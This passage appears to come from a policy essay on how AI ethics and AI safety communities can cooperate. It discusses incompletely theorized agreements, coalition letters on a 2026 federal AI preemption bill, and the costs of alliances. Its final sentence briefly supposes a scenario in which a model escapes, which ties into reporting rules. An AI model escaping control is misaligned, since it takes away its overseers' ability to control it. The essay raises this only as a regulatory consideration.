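Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, suggest that the communities can cooperate more closely without first settling their differences. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do and leave open the deeper reasons for it. Researchers with near-term and long-term concerns could then work together on selected policies that serve both.

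The November letter is very close to what they had in mind. Its signatories didn't have to agree about extinction, or even about whether a biased loan decision and a bioweapon belong in the same category. Similarly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent in state legislatures jointly asked Congress to remove the override from the June draft.

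Such agreements work best for blocking proposals. People can oppose a bill for different reasons as long as they agree that it is worse than no bill, but to support one they have to accept every clause, so their different priorities matter again. This probably explains much of what happened between June and July. A letter to Congress opposing one draft also includes no procedure for deciding whether the next draft is good enough.

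The groups could have formed a committee of five lawyers, chosen from both communities, to compare the two texts and publish a common account of which state laws each would override. This would have taken each lawyer perhaps two weeks, and every organization would still have decided for itself. In Collins's terms, the committee would be a small collective with one task, and setting it up would fulfil a collectivization duty.

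Joint institutions are a slower remedy. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. If it leans towards safety, as some experts thought, the two communities may only coexist there without working together. Reserving half the programme committee for each community would help more than an inclusive name. If Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas are right that the communities overlap, some people already belong to both, and putting them in touch with a bill's drafters is easier than founding a new institution.

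The main objection to this kind of unity is that groups lose independence. A member of an alliance may keep quiet about an ally's bad argument, or oppose a bill it privately thinks is good because its allies oppose it. In July, Encode and Public Knowledge were free to say that the revised bill was better. If they had promised in June to act only with the other groups, they might have had to keep that to themselves, and the sponsors would have had less reason to make changes. Legislators also learn more from several groups that reach the same view separately than from one statement signed by many groups.

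Gendreau raises a related worry about how much members of Collins's collectives must know about a group's decision-making before we can say they are committed to it. The signatories in June included Baltimore Clayworks, a pottery centre. It could read a letter and decide whether it agreed, but it could hardly follow a steering committee's negotiations over the legal meaning of "development", and it would be unfair to hold it to whatever the committee accepted.

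The objection is convincing against mergers and promises to vote as a bloc, but none of the six duties requires either. A safety group can refer cases, say publicly what it hasn't assessed and refuse to trade away a privacy law, and still write that civil rights groups are wrong about federal audits. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and in November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. In the dispute over the next bill, the two fields will need some of this cooperation to work out which laws qualify, because an expert on catastrophic risk may not notice that a weak-looking state rule is the only one that helps tenants, and a housing expert may miss which reporting deadline matters when a model escapes.
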